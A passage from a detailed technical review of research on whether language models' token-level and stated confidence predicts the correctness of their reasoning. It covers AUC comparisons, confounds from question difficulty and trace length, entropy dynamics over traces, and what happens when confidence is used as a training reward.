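Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested five smaller models on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. On GSM8K, self-certainty had an AUC of 0.49 for Llama 3.1, 0.57 for Llama 3.2, 0.69 for Qwen2.5, 0.70 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for Qwen3. The order roughly follows how much reasoning training each model had, which fits the idea that this training makes confidence informative. But on ProntoQA the same models fell between 0.55 and 0.62 in no clear order, and GPT-OSS-20B, which is also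 a reasoning model, doesn't seem to fit the idea either.

The team also trained classifiers on how uncertainty changed over a trace, using features such as its slope. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, this raised the AUC from 0.49 to 0.78, so the token probabilities contained information about correctness that the plain average had lost. But the classifiers needed training traces already labeled as correct or incorrect, and the better of the two classifiers reached only 0.52 for Qwen2.5 on ProntoQA.

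For factual recall, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions from a benchmark called TriviaQA. The model answered without reasoning first. Their results are in the last two rows of this table, below those of Grünefeld and colleagues on GSM8K and ProntoQA and those of Zhou and colleagues on AIME and GPQA:

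| Data | Models | Measure | Pairs compared | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | Same question | 0.62 |
| AIME 2024 | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | All pairs | 0.85 |
| AIME 2025 | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | Same question | 0.64 |
| AIME 2025 | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | All pairs | 0.83 |
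| GPQA | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | Same question | 0.58 |
| GPQA | Five reasoning models, averaged | Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | All pairs | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | Five models, 0.5B to 8B | Self-certainty | Different questions | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| ProntoQA | Five models, 0.5B to 8B | Self-certainty | Different questions | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | Log-probability of the answer | Different questions | 0.76 |
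| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence | Different questions | 0.74 |

Only the "same question" rows are directly relevant to a confidence reward. For the reasoning models, the values in the other rows are consistently higher than the same-question values. The remaining models have no same-question figure for comparison.

Raw confidence scores are even less comparable across subjects than AUCs. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens containing digits had an average self-certainty of 19.5, against 11.7 for ordinary words. A trace full of arithmetic will therefore look more confident than one written in prose, regardless of whether either is correct.

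The table omits code because Jin and colleagues pooled programs from different problems. A single AUC for code would also be a poor guide, since the link between confidence and correctness reversed direction between the base and instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder.

The evidence on other languages is indirect. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* tests small Qwen and Llama models on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. At each reasoning step, the researchers sampled two, four or eight continuations and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. The models started much less accurate in Danish, but their accuracy rose by about the same proportion as in English, and the 1.5B Qwen model was up to four times as accurate as with greedy decoding.

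The candidates at each step continue the same text, so this is roughly a within-question test, and using confidence improved accuracy in both languages. But the test measures the gain in accuracy, not the gap in confidence between right and wrong traces. A model with very low initial accuracy could also gain a lot just by finishing its answers in the expected form.

### Correlations over groups of traces

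Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, report figures that look much stronger. They sampled 25 traces per question from eight model variants: two sizes of GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort each, plus a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model. The benchmarks were the two AIME sets, GPQA and HMMT, another student mathematics competition. Averaged over the 32 model-benchmark pairs, the correlation with accuracy was 0.605 for self-certainty, 0.571 for negative entropy, 0.527 for average log-probability and 0.219 for negative perplexity.

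The paper's own measure, the deep-thinking ratio, did best at 0.687. It is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until its last layers.

For each of these correlations, Chen and colleagues sorted the traces by a measure, split them into five equal groups and calculated each group's accuracy. Each correlation is therefore over five points. Averaging removes nearly all the noise in single traces, so it can make a tiny effect look like a perfect correlation.

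Suppose the five groups have evenly spaced confidence scores and accuracies of 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%. The correlation between confidence and correctness is exactly 1 across the groups but about 0.06 across individual traces, and the AUC is 0.53. A correlation of 0.605 across groups could therefore occur with an AUC barely above 0.5 or well above it.

The perplexity results show how fragile the five-point method is. Negative perplexity is −exp(−x), where x is the average log-probability of the trace, so it ranks traces in the same order as log-probability. The two measures must therefore produce the same five groups with the same accuracies, and only the spacing of the groups along the confidence axis can differ. Yet the mean correlation is 0.527 for one and 0.219 for the other. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort on HMMT, the correlation is −0.695 with log-probability and +0.549 with negative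 perplexity. A few traces with very high perplexity would be enough to cause these differences.

With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Self-certainty exceeds this threshold in 11 of the 32 combinations. Seven of those are on GPQA, which has 198 questions to AIME's 30, so each group averages over far more traces. GPQA had the strongest link between confidence and correctness in this study, but the weakest within-question link in Zhou and colleagues' work. The two findings don't conflict, because larger groups average out more noise without making confidence better at choosing between two traces.

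The signs of the correlations are probably more informative than their sizes. Self-certainty was negatively correlated with accuracy in only three combinations, each with a different model. For Qwen3, log-probability and entropy had strong negative correlations with accuracy on both AIME 2024 and HMMT, while self-certainty had a weak negative correlation on AIME 2024 and a strong positive one on HMMT. This agrees with the within-question results, where self-certainty worked for Qwen3 and entropy didn't.

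### Easy questions

When traces from all questions are sorted together, the correlation between confidence and accuracy also reflects how hard the questions are. If there were 25 confident, correct traces for the pen problem and 25 hesitant, mostly wrong ones for a very hard competition problem, the most confident groups would contain only pen traces. The correlation would then be high even if confidence were useless for choosing among the attempts at the competition problem.

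Something like this seems to happen with GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies. At high effort, Chen and colleagues found correlations for self-certainty of 0.49 on AIME 2025, 0.86 on AIME 2024 and 0.92 on GPQA. Zhou and colleagues found an AUC of 0.68 over all pairs of right and wrong traces, but 0.53 for pairs from the same question. The settings may have differed, but a model's confidence can correlate strongly with correctness over groups and still be almost no help in choosing between two answers to one question.

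Difficulty may also explain why, in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, right traces had higher self-certainty than wrong ones from the first reasoning steps in all five models. The researchers ran each problem eight times with greedy decoding, which should give much the same text each time, so the right and wrong traces mostly came from different problems. Differences in difficulty would produce this pattern, because a model can start an easy problem with confidence and will usually get it right.

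Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the between-question link between confidence and correctness comes from extreme cases. When they compared pairs of questions, the one a model solved more often also had the higher average self-certainty 73% of the time. After they removed questions that a model always or never solved, this fell to 66%, close enough to the within-question AUC of 0.615 that the difference could be noise. Much of the between-question link therefore comes from the contrast between questions a model always solves and questions it never solves.

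Their results also hint that confidence separates right from wrong traces less well on questions the model solves about half the time. The AUC of 0.615 gives every question equal weight. If every pair of a right and a wrong trace gets equal weight instead, these questions count most because they have the most such pairs, and the AUC drops to 0.584. For Gemma 4 26B it drops from 0.573 to 0.501, but for Qwen3-32B it hardly changes.

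Separation must therefore be weaker on evenly balanced questions than on lopsided ones. A verified reward also has its largest effect under GRPO on the balanced questions, so a confidence reward seems to be a poor substitute for an answer key there.

### Long wrong traces

The second confound is trace length. In the Danish and English experiments, wrong traces often ran to the maximum number of reasoning steps, with self-certainty falling along the way. Traces that finished within about five to ten steps were more likely to be right. Most confidence measures average over the whole trace, so a long stretch of lower confidence lowers its score.

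For example, suppose two traces both average a self-certainty of 20 over their first 1,000 tokens. One stops there with the right answer. The other gets stuck and spends another 1,000 tokens rechecking its work at a self-certainty of 14, which lowers its average to 17, and it ends with the wrong answer. Average self-certainty ranks this pair correctly, but so would ranking the shorter trace higher. If a third trace reached the right answer and then spent 1,000 tokens rechecking it at a self-certainty of 14, it would also average 17 and tie with the wrong trace.

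In Chen and colleagues' results, the number of tokens in a trace tracks accuracy nearly as well as self-certainty, the best confidence measure. Over the same 32 combinations, the mean correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for token count and 0.605 for self-certainty.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at low effort, its longer traces were more often right on three of the four benchmarks. Length correlated with accuracy at 0.50 on AIME 2025, 0.68 on GPQA and 0.87 on HMMT, while self-certainty correlated with accuracy at 0.80, 1.00 and 0.88. If confidence only stood in for brevity, the self-certainty correlations should have been negative. They may still reflect the difficulty of the questions.

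A voting experiment in the same paper comes closer to a within-question test. The team sampled 48 answers per problem and took a majority vote, using either all of them, the shortest half or the half with the highest self-certainty over their first 50 tokens. These are accuracies averaged over the four benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | All 48 answers | Shortest half | Most self-certain half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
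| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 84.8 | 81.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.1 |

Confidence beat length on one model and lost to it on the other, and discarding the less confident half didn't improve the vote for either model. The experiment was meant to reduce computation, but if early self-certainty were good at finding right answers, the vote should also have improved. Chen and colleagues don't report a vote over a random half, which would show how much accuracy a model loses just by having fewer votes.

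Researchers usually count a trace that hits the length limit as wrong, whatever it was about to conclude, which strengthens the link between length and error. Grünefeld and colleagues instead dropped traces that gave no answer even with extra room to finish, about 10% of the traces from their two reasoning models. Their AUCs may therefore depend less on length, but they also leave out some of the models' failures.

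### Stated confidence in closed models

Outsiders generally can't see the full token probabilities of closed models, so the evidence for these models is about stated confidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer (a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man) and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Lee ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026, varying how the prompt described the texts.

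In this table, accuracy is for prompts that gave no background, where guessing would score 33%. The other columns combine four versions of the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.143 |
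| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.015 |

Confidence had a statistically significant positive correlation with correctness only for Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, so its confidence could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

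Even the one positive result, a correlation of 0.119, is weak. Its p-value of 0.032 assumes that the 324 matches are independent, but they came from 108 sessions, and one wrong match in a session forces another. With a sample size of 108, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.22. In addition, roughly four fifths of the model's errors came from the version of the prompt that introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final. If the model was less confident with that prompt, the correlation could reflect a difference between prompts, much as pooled AUCs reflect differences between questions.

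These numbers are only roughly comparable with the token-level evidence. If confidence scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, Claude Fable 5's correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, similar to the within-question figures for self-certainty. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's corresponds to about 0.33, far below anything in the table of token-level results. The positive result is therefore about the same size as the token-level ones, and the main difference is how often confidence is higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

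The task probably accounts for much of that. Lee chose texts that contradict a stereotype, in which the youngest writer gave the most formal answer. The more strongly a model treats formality as a sign of age, the more confident it will be in a wrong answer. Ordinary mathematics problems aren't chosen to mislead in this way. The study also uses only three texts, on one topic and in one language, and Lee presents it as a case study.

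Lee's models also didn't work through a long solution before stating their confidence, so we can't assume the result holds for mathematics or code. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for confidence after a finished trace, the 0 or 1 alone was nearly useless for choosing between traces.

The trivia experiment compared stated confidence with token-level confidence (log-probability) in Gemma 3 27B. The two separated right from wrong answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76, and stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.13 against 0.20. But Kumaran and colleagues found that the two measures carry different information. When they showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Stated confidence predicted which wrong answers the model would accept (AUC 0.74), while log-probability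 did no better than chance (0.48).

Stated confidence is therefore not just a noisy version of the token probabilities. A closed model could have informative token probabilities and misleading stated confidence, or the reverse, and outsiders who can test only its stated confidence couldn't tell which.

### Right answers and valid reasoning

In all these tests, a trace counts as correct if its final answer is correct. For the pen problem, a model could write that 3 × 12 = 38 and then that 38 − 12 = 26, and the trace would still count as correct because the two mistakes cancel.

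Checking every step in ordinary text is difficult, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program knows exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. Then they tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

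| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, just over half of the invalid traces would have looked fine to a reader who saw only the trace. Every equation in these traces was correct, but nearly all of the traces used a wrong quantity at some step. The final answer can still be correct if, for instance, the wrong quantity has the same value as the right one.

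Lucky answers are more common here than in ordinary mathematics because all arithmetic is modulo 23. There are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. The paper also warns against extrapolating from such a small model to frontier systems. But it shows that right answers can become a much weaker sign of valid reasoning when problems are harder than those a model trained on, even if all the training examples were valid.

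The study doesn't measure confidence, but it affects how to read the AUCs. If confidence tracked the soundness of the steps, lucky right answers would often have low confidence, and an AUC based on final answers would understate how informative confidence is. If confidence tracked only how familiar the text looks, a confident but invalid trace would raise the AUC whenever its answer was right. We can't tell from an AUC of 0.6 which of these is happening. Rewards verified against an answer key have the same problem, since they would also reinforce the trace with the two cancelling mistakes.

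### A measurement that could settle the dispute

A fairly simple experiment would settle how strongly confidence is linked to correctness, though it would take a lot of compute. Researchers would collect hundreds of traces per question from several models not trained on confidence, covering mathematics, code, science and more than one language. They would then calculate the AUC separately for each question and for several confidence measures.

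Estimating the AUC for a single question takes hundreds of traces because the estimate is noisy. With eight right and eight wrong traces, the standard error is about 0.15, so an estimate of 0.6 could easily come from a question on which confidence is uninformative or misleading. With 256 of each, it is under 0.03. Zhou and colleagues already have about that many traces for mathematics and science.

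The most useful result would be a plot of each question's AUC against how often the model solves it, rather than an average over questions. An average AUC of 0.6 could mean 0.6 on every question, or 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the rest, in which case a confidence reward would push the model towards its wrong answers on half the questions. If the AUC stays well above 0.5 on questions the model usually gets wrong, the model can learn something from confidence there. If it falls below 0.5, training will mostly reinforce the model's most common answer, as it does in the pen example when the model favours 36.

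Researchers should also compute each AUC by comparing only traces of similar length, and again using length as the score. Confidence would have to clearly outperform length to be a useful signal of correctness. On problems where a program can check the steps, researchers could test whether confidence predicts a valid trace instead of a right answer, and see whether the AUC rises or falls. To include closed models, they could ask each model to state its confidence after it finishes the trace.

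## Which part of the reasoning carries the signal

Intuitor and RENT both average confidence over every token in a trace, which makes sense if confidence is about equally informative throughout. Before training with RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the entropy of different parts of a response tracked accuracy on three datasets.

### The end of the trace

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared nine selections of tokens, including the first and last chunks of the response, the last ten tokens, random tokens, everything after an equals sign, and the final answer alone. Confidence correlated positively with accuracy for most selections, and the correlation was strongest towards the end of the response. It was much stronger for the last chunk than for the first.

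Confidence in the first chunk may predict correctness poorly because the opening of a solution gives little indication of how it will turn out. The two sample solutions in the paper begin "To determine Jaymee's age" and "To find the value of", and a model could open that way whether or not it went on to make a mistake. This fits the voting experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which keeping the traces with the highest self-certainty over their first 50 tokens did not improve the vote.

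Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the final answer's tokens had a low correlation with accuracy, and they concluded that it is poorly calibrated. This is surprising because their introduction singles out those tokens as especially informative. The finding suggests that the useful signal lies late in the trace, more in the text around the answer than in the answer itself.

The team don't describe comparing traces for the same question, so some of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty. They also compared the correlations before training, so the results don't show which selection would work best as a reward.

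### An answer that the text already implies

Written reasoning may itself weaken the signal in the answer tokens. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate on the harder tasks, but it made the probability of the answer a worse guide to its correctness.

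They scored each confidence measure with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, they discard answers from the least confident upwards and track the error rate among those that remain. The ratio is 1 if the measure ranks answers as well as possible, 0 if it does no better than discarding at random, and negative if it does worse. These are the results for an 8B Qwen3 model on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures:

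| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 63.6 | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Token entropy of the answer | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is right | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

In the version trained to reason, the answer's own probability was useless for finding mistakes, although that version was the most accurate.

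Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. A model computes the probability of its answer given everything it has written so far, which by the end of the reasoning usually points to one answer. Suppose that in the pen problem a model fails to subtract the ten pens Ana gave away and writes "3 × 12 = 36, so Ana has 36 pens left". The model then gives 36 a very high probability, because any other answer would contradict the previous sentence. The probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong.

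If c is the reasoning and a is the answer it reaches, the change in confidence is

Δs = s(a | q, c) − s(a | q)

where s is the confidence measure and q is the question. Welch and colleagues argue that Δs is positive on average and about the same for right and wrong answers. In one test on MathVista, they tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer as the reasoning progressed, and it rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

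An equal rise in confidence doesn't fully explain the poor ranking, though, because it wouldn't change the order of the answers. The rise has to vary between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. One such reason is repetition, as the models were more confident in answers that their reasoning mentioned more often, even among wrong answers. Length doesn't explain this, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

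To test the role of repetition, the team hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. They used 3,900 everyday questions about photographs, all with reasoning that mentioned the answer. The rejection ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer raised it to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

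On MathVista, the same test recovered about a fifth of the loss, from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. The pen problem suggests that this is because a line of mathematical working can determine the answer without stating it. With 26 hidden but "36 − 10 =" left in place, the answer is still nearly certain.

In the most extreme case, the 8B model answered the same question several times in one conversation, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in view. On 200 MathVista problems, its first answers had some uncertainty, but after one round its confidence was close to certainty and stayed there. Welch and colleagues say the model became more committed to repeating itself without becoming more accurate. They give no accuracy figures for the separate rounds, but it seems unlikely that the model learned anything by rereading its own answer.

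Agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem because each sample starts its reasoning from scratch. It can still fail. On a pet-breed identification task where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, prompting the 8B model to reason reduced the ratio for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264. Agreement also gives one score per question, which GRPO would cancel out, so training methods use it as majority voting.

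### Whether text-only models do the same

The mechanism doesn't depend on images. Any model that writes its answer after its reasoning computes the answer's probability the same way, and the repeated answers in the last experiment were text. But both experiments that directly test the cause, by hiding the answer or repeating it, used vision-language models. Images may also make the effect worse, because a model can misread a picture and then reason from it to a firm conclusion.

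For text-only models, the evidence is indirect but points the same way. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the answer's tokens was a poor guide to accuracy. Althoubi's result for Qwen3-8B is closer evidence, since a high probability for the answer predicted correctness with the reasoning phase off and error with it on. Implicit answer conditioning would produce both results, but neither rules out other causes.

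A third result probably doesn't count as support, although it appears to. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who led the work on Intuitor) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. Expected calibration error for token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. The rise mostly shows that long traces are wrong more often, not that the model became more overconfident as it wrote. The confidence scores hardly varied. At the first step they all lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while overall accuracy was 63%, and that gap accounts for nearly all of the initial error. Few traces had an eighth step (42 in one of the paper's tables and 25 in another), and an error of 0.312 implies that only about half of those were right.

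Even if text-only models behave like vision-language models, the effect on an average over the whole trace may be small, because a three-token answer makes up only 1% of a 300-token trace. But every token after a mistake is also conditioned on it, so a model that miscalculates early can write the rest of a wrong solution with high confidence.

### An uncertain phase and a confident phase

Other researchers have studied how confidence changes over a trace, because the pattern may carry information that an average loses. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He et al., ICML 2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model is uncertain and usually wrong if forced to answer. Then its uncertainty drops abruptly, and its answers become stable and much more often right.

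Xu and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by interrupting it every 128 tokens, prompting it for an answer, and averaging the token entropy of the reply. They used 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic. For a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model, accuracy was below 20% in the uncertain phase and above 60% in the confident phase.

The change looks abrupt partly because of how the team drew the average curve. They lined up the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell fastest, which guarantees a sharp drop there even if many traces declined in several smaller steps. The lasting difference in entropy before and after the drop is better evidence of two phases, and the team also show individual traces with abrupt drops.

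In three models, the change came about 30% to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. Traces that settled earlier were more often right, with correlations between settling point and correctness of −0.26 to −0.45, but differences in problem difficulty could explain much of that.

Xu and colleagues used the pattern to stop the model once it had settled. Their method is CUSUM, a standard technique for detecting a change in a sequence of measurements. From the 100 sample problems, they estimated how likely each entropy value is in the confident phase (f₁) and in the uncertain phase (f₀). Each new reading Hᵢ then updates a running score:

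Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + log(f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ)))

The model stops when the score reaches a threshold. A reading that is twice as likely in the confident phase as in the uncertain phase adds 0.69 to the score. With a threshold of 3, it takes five such readings in a row to stop the model, so a single low reading during an uncertain stretch isn't enough.

The team tested this on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Two of the alternatives in this table, DEER and Dynasor, are also methods for stopping early. DEER stops at the first highly confident answer, and Dynasor stops when the answer keeps repeating. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks:

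| Model | Finish normally | CUSUM | DEER | Dynasor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.0 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.3 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Average | 64.3 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 58.7 |

CUSUM clearly beat the other two methods, but it was 1.3 points less accurate than letting the model finish. Xu and colleagues report that it saved 11.1% of tokens, but the average token counts in their results give a saving of about 10.1%.

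This saving is small, given how much text models are supposed to write after finding the right answer. The team report that this text often makes up more than 30% of the trace. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, also find that reasoning models keep revising their answers after reaching the correct one. But Xu and colleagues found this redundancy mainly on easy problems, and the saving was measured on hard benchmarks.

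For a confidence reward, the more relevant test is whether the final CUSUM score can be used to choose between traces for the same question. The team sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and weighted each trace's vote by its score. With all 64 votes, Qwen3-4B scored 3.33 points higher than with a plain majority vote, or one more problem. Weighted voting also did better for the other two models. Still, the score keeps growing for as long as a settled model goes on writing, so a trace that settles early and keeps going can outweigh one that stops once it settles.

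Implicit answer conditioning should also be strongest in the confident phase. Xu and colleagues measure entropy on the tokens of an answer that follows the reasoning, a kind of measure that stopped being useful in vision-language models. Accuracy may be much higher in the confident phase mainly because the model often has no answer before then. In that case, low entropy would do little to separate correct traces from wrong ones that have also settled on an answer.

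### Entropy that never rises

Zhao's main finding is about answer entropy, which Zhao estimated by having the model complete the solution five times after each step of a trace and calculating the entropy of the five answers. A trace counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

On the 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the monotone traces were right, against 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness (Spearman correlation −0.06), and right traces had a slightly smaller average fall than wrong ones. Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters, rather than the size of the fall.

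Three hundred problems is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 9.5 to 34.3 points. Zhao also ran larger tests and one on a second model:

| Data | Model | Traces | Monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K sample | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 300 | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K sample | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 300 | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% |
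| GSM8K, full test set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,319 | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 500 | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

The gap has the same direction every time, but its size in the first row is doubtful. The model got 63% of the 300 problems right, but the same model got about 90% on the full test set from which they were randomly sampled. A random sample that large would almost never differ by so much, so something else about the first run must have been different. Three more runs with other random seeds gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, which suggests about 10 points is a better estimate for GSM8K.

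The definition also helps explain why total entropy reduction doesn't predict anything. If all five completions of the pen problem give 26 after every step, entropy is zero throughout, so the trace is monotone but its total reduction is zero. When the model is sure from the start, the question is usually easy, and easy questions pull down the total reduction for right traces.

One dissenting answer out of five is enough to raise entropy from zero to 0.50 nats, so on a harder question, a trace can easily fail the test by chance. (This coarseness also undermines one of Zhao's robustness checks. The result did not change for tolerances from 0 to 0.10, but with five answers, two different entropy values are always more than 0.10 apart.)

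Zhao tried to remove the effect of difficulty by controlling for trace length, question length, and how often three separate attempts at the question agreed. Monotone traces still had more than twice the odds of being correct. This is decent evidence that monotonicity isn't only a measure of difficulty, although agreement among three attempts is a crude measure of difficulty. The study has one trace per question, so it can't test whether monotone traces are more often correct than other traces for the same question.

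Some methods that use less compute also work about as well as monotonicity for deciding which answers to trust. On the 300 problems, the monotone flag alone had an AUC of 0.59. When Zhao averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, ranking traces from shortest to longest did as well as monotonicity (0.310 against 0.311, where lower is better). At the cut-off that kept 221 problems, agreement among three complete attempts got 70.6% right, against 68.8% for monotonicity, and used about 830 tokens per problem instead of 1,500.

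### Spikes of uncertainty

*EDIS* (2026) looks for sudden bursts of uncertainty in the reasoning tokens by counting two kinds of spike in token entropy, a sustained rise and a sharp rebound from an earlier low. In its example, a correct trace had a spike total of 7 and a wrong one had 51.5, with the spikes clustered where the reasoning failed. The resulting score differed between the two traces by a factor of 14, while mean entropy differed by a factor of 3.6.

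Those two factors can't show that one measure is better than the other. Squaring mean entropy would raise its factor from 3.6 to about 13 without changing how it ranks any two traces. Mean entropy also ranked this pair correctly, and two traces chosen as an illustration are weak evidence. *Diagnosing Dynamic Instability in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly claims that the strength and timing of instability in the token probabilities predict whether the reasoning will fail.

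Penalizing every spike in uncertainty would conflict with the evidence on forking tokens, where a model sometimes corrects a solution after becoming uncertain about it. In Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digit problem, for example, the penalty would lower the trace's score just as the reasoning improved.

### Whether the patterns agree and need labels

In these studies, a trace whose uncertainty falls and stays low is more often right than one whose uncertainty keeps rising again. Xu and colleagues' single drop is monotone, so it is compatible with Zhao's result. Work on information density, which measures how evenly a model's reasoning spreads information, is also consistent with this pattern. Across seven benchmarks, good traces moved smoothly from step to step but spread their information unevenly over the whole trace.

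The findings agree less than they seem to, because the groups measure different things. Xu and colleagues use the token entropy of a forced answer, Zhao uses disagreement among sampled answers, and *EDIS* uses the entropy of the reasoning tokens. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning affects the first two measures very differently, so a trace could become certain by one measure while remaining uncertain by another.

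Researchers can compute all three patterns without an answer key. Xu and colleagues need sample traces to estimate their two distributions, but not correct answers, and Zhao's rule uses only the model's own completions. Researchers did need an answer key to find out that the patterns correlate with correctness. Anyone who applies a fixed rule to a new model or subject is assuming that the relationship still holds there.

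Grünefeld and colleagues avoid that assumption by learning the relationship from labelled traces, and their classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.807. Their gain over average self-certainty for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K is the best evidence here that averaging loses useful information. But a method meant to work without an answer key can use such a classifier only if it transfers to subjects that have no labels.

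Compute also limits the label-free rules. Zhao's method takes about 25 extra completions per trace, and GRPO would need them for every trace in every group. Averaging over the last part of the trace would take no more compute than averaging over all of it, and Prabhudesai and colleagues' results make it the obvious first alternative to try. Someone could test it on existing data by comparing its within-question AUC with that of the whole-trace average.

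## What happens to the link when confidence becomes the reward

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models that were not trained on confidence. When confidence becomes the reward, training favours anything that raises it, and reaching the right answer is only one way to do that. The link between confidence and correctness may therefore weaken as the model learns, even if it held before training.

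Two experiments gave opposite results. Zhao and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on MATH500 from a model trained with Intuitor and from one trained with verified rewards. Right answers had higher self-certainty in both models, but the Intuitor model separated right from wrong more clearly, with a larger effect size and a lower p-value. Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Intuitor, ran a similar test on LiveCodeBench. The model trained with verified rewards separated right programs from wrong ones better on all four confidence measures. Training on confidence had raised the confidence scores of both right and wrong programs.

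### Collapse on programming problems

Jin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length from 800,000 reasoning samples. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems with rewards verified by running test cases, and separately with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, low token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the top two tokens. Each update used 64 problems with 16 traces per problem, so 105 updates made one pass through the data. They did not penalize drift from the starting model.

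With verified rewards, accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 rose to 15.4% by step 100. With the token-entropy reward, it peaked earlier and higher, reaching 16.6% at step 30, and with log-probability it peaked at 15.1% at step 50. Accuracy then levelled off or declined with all four confidence rewards, falling furthest with self-certainty, to 9.3% by step 200.

The early lead is too small to mean much. The benchmark has 279 problems and the team sampled four answers to each, so chance alone could move a score by about a point, and 16.6% is the best of many checkpoints. The changes in the text itself were much larger:

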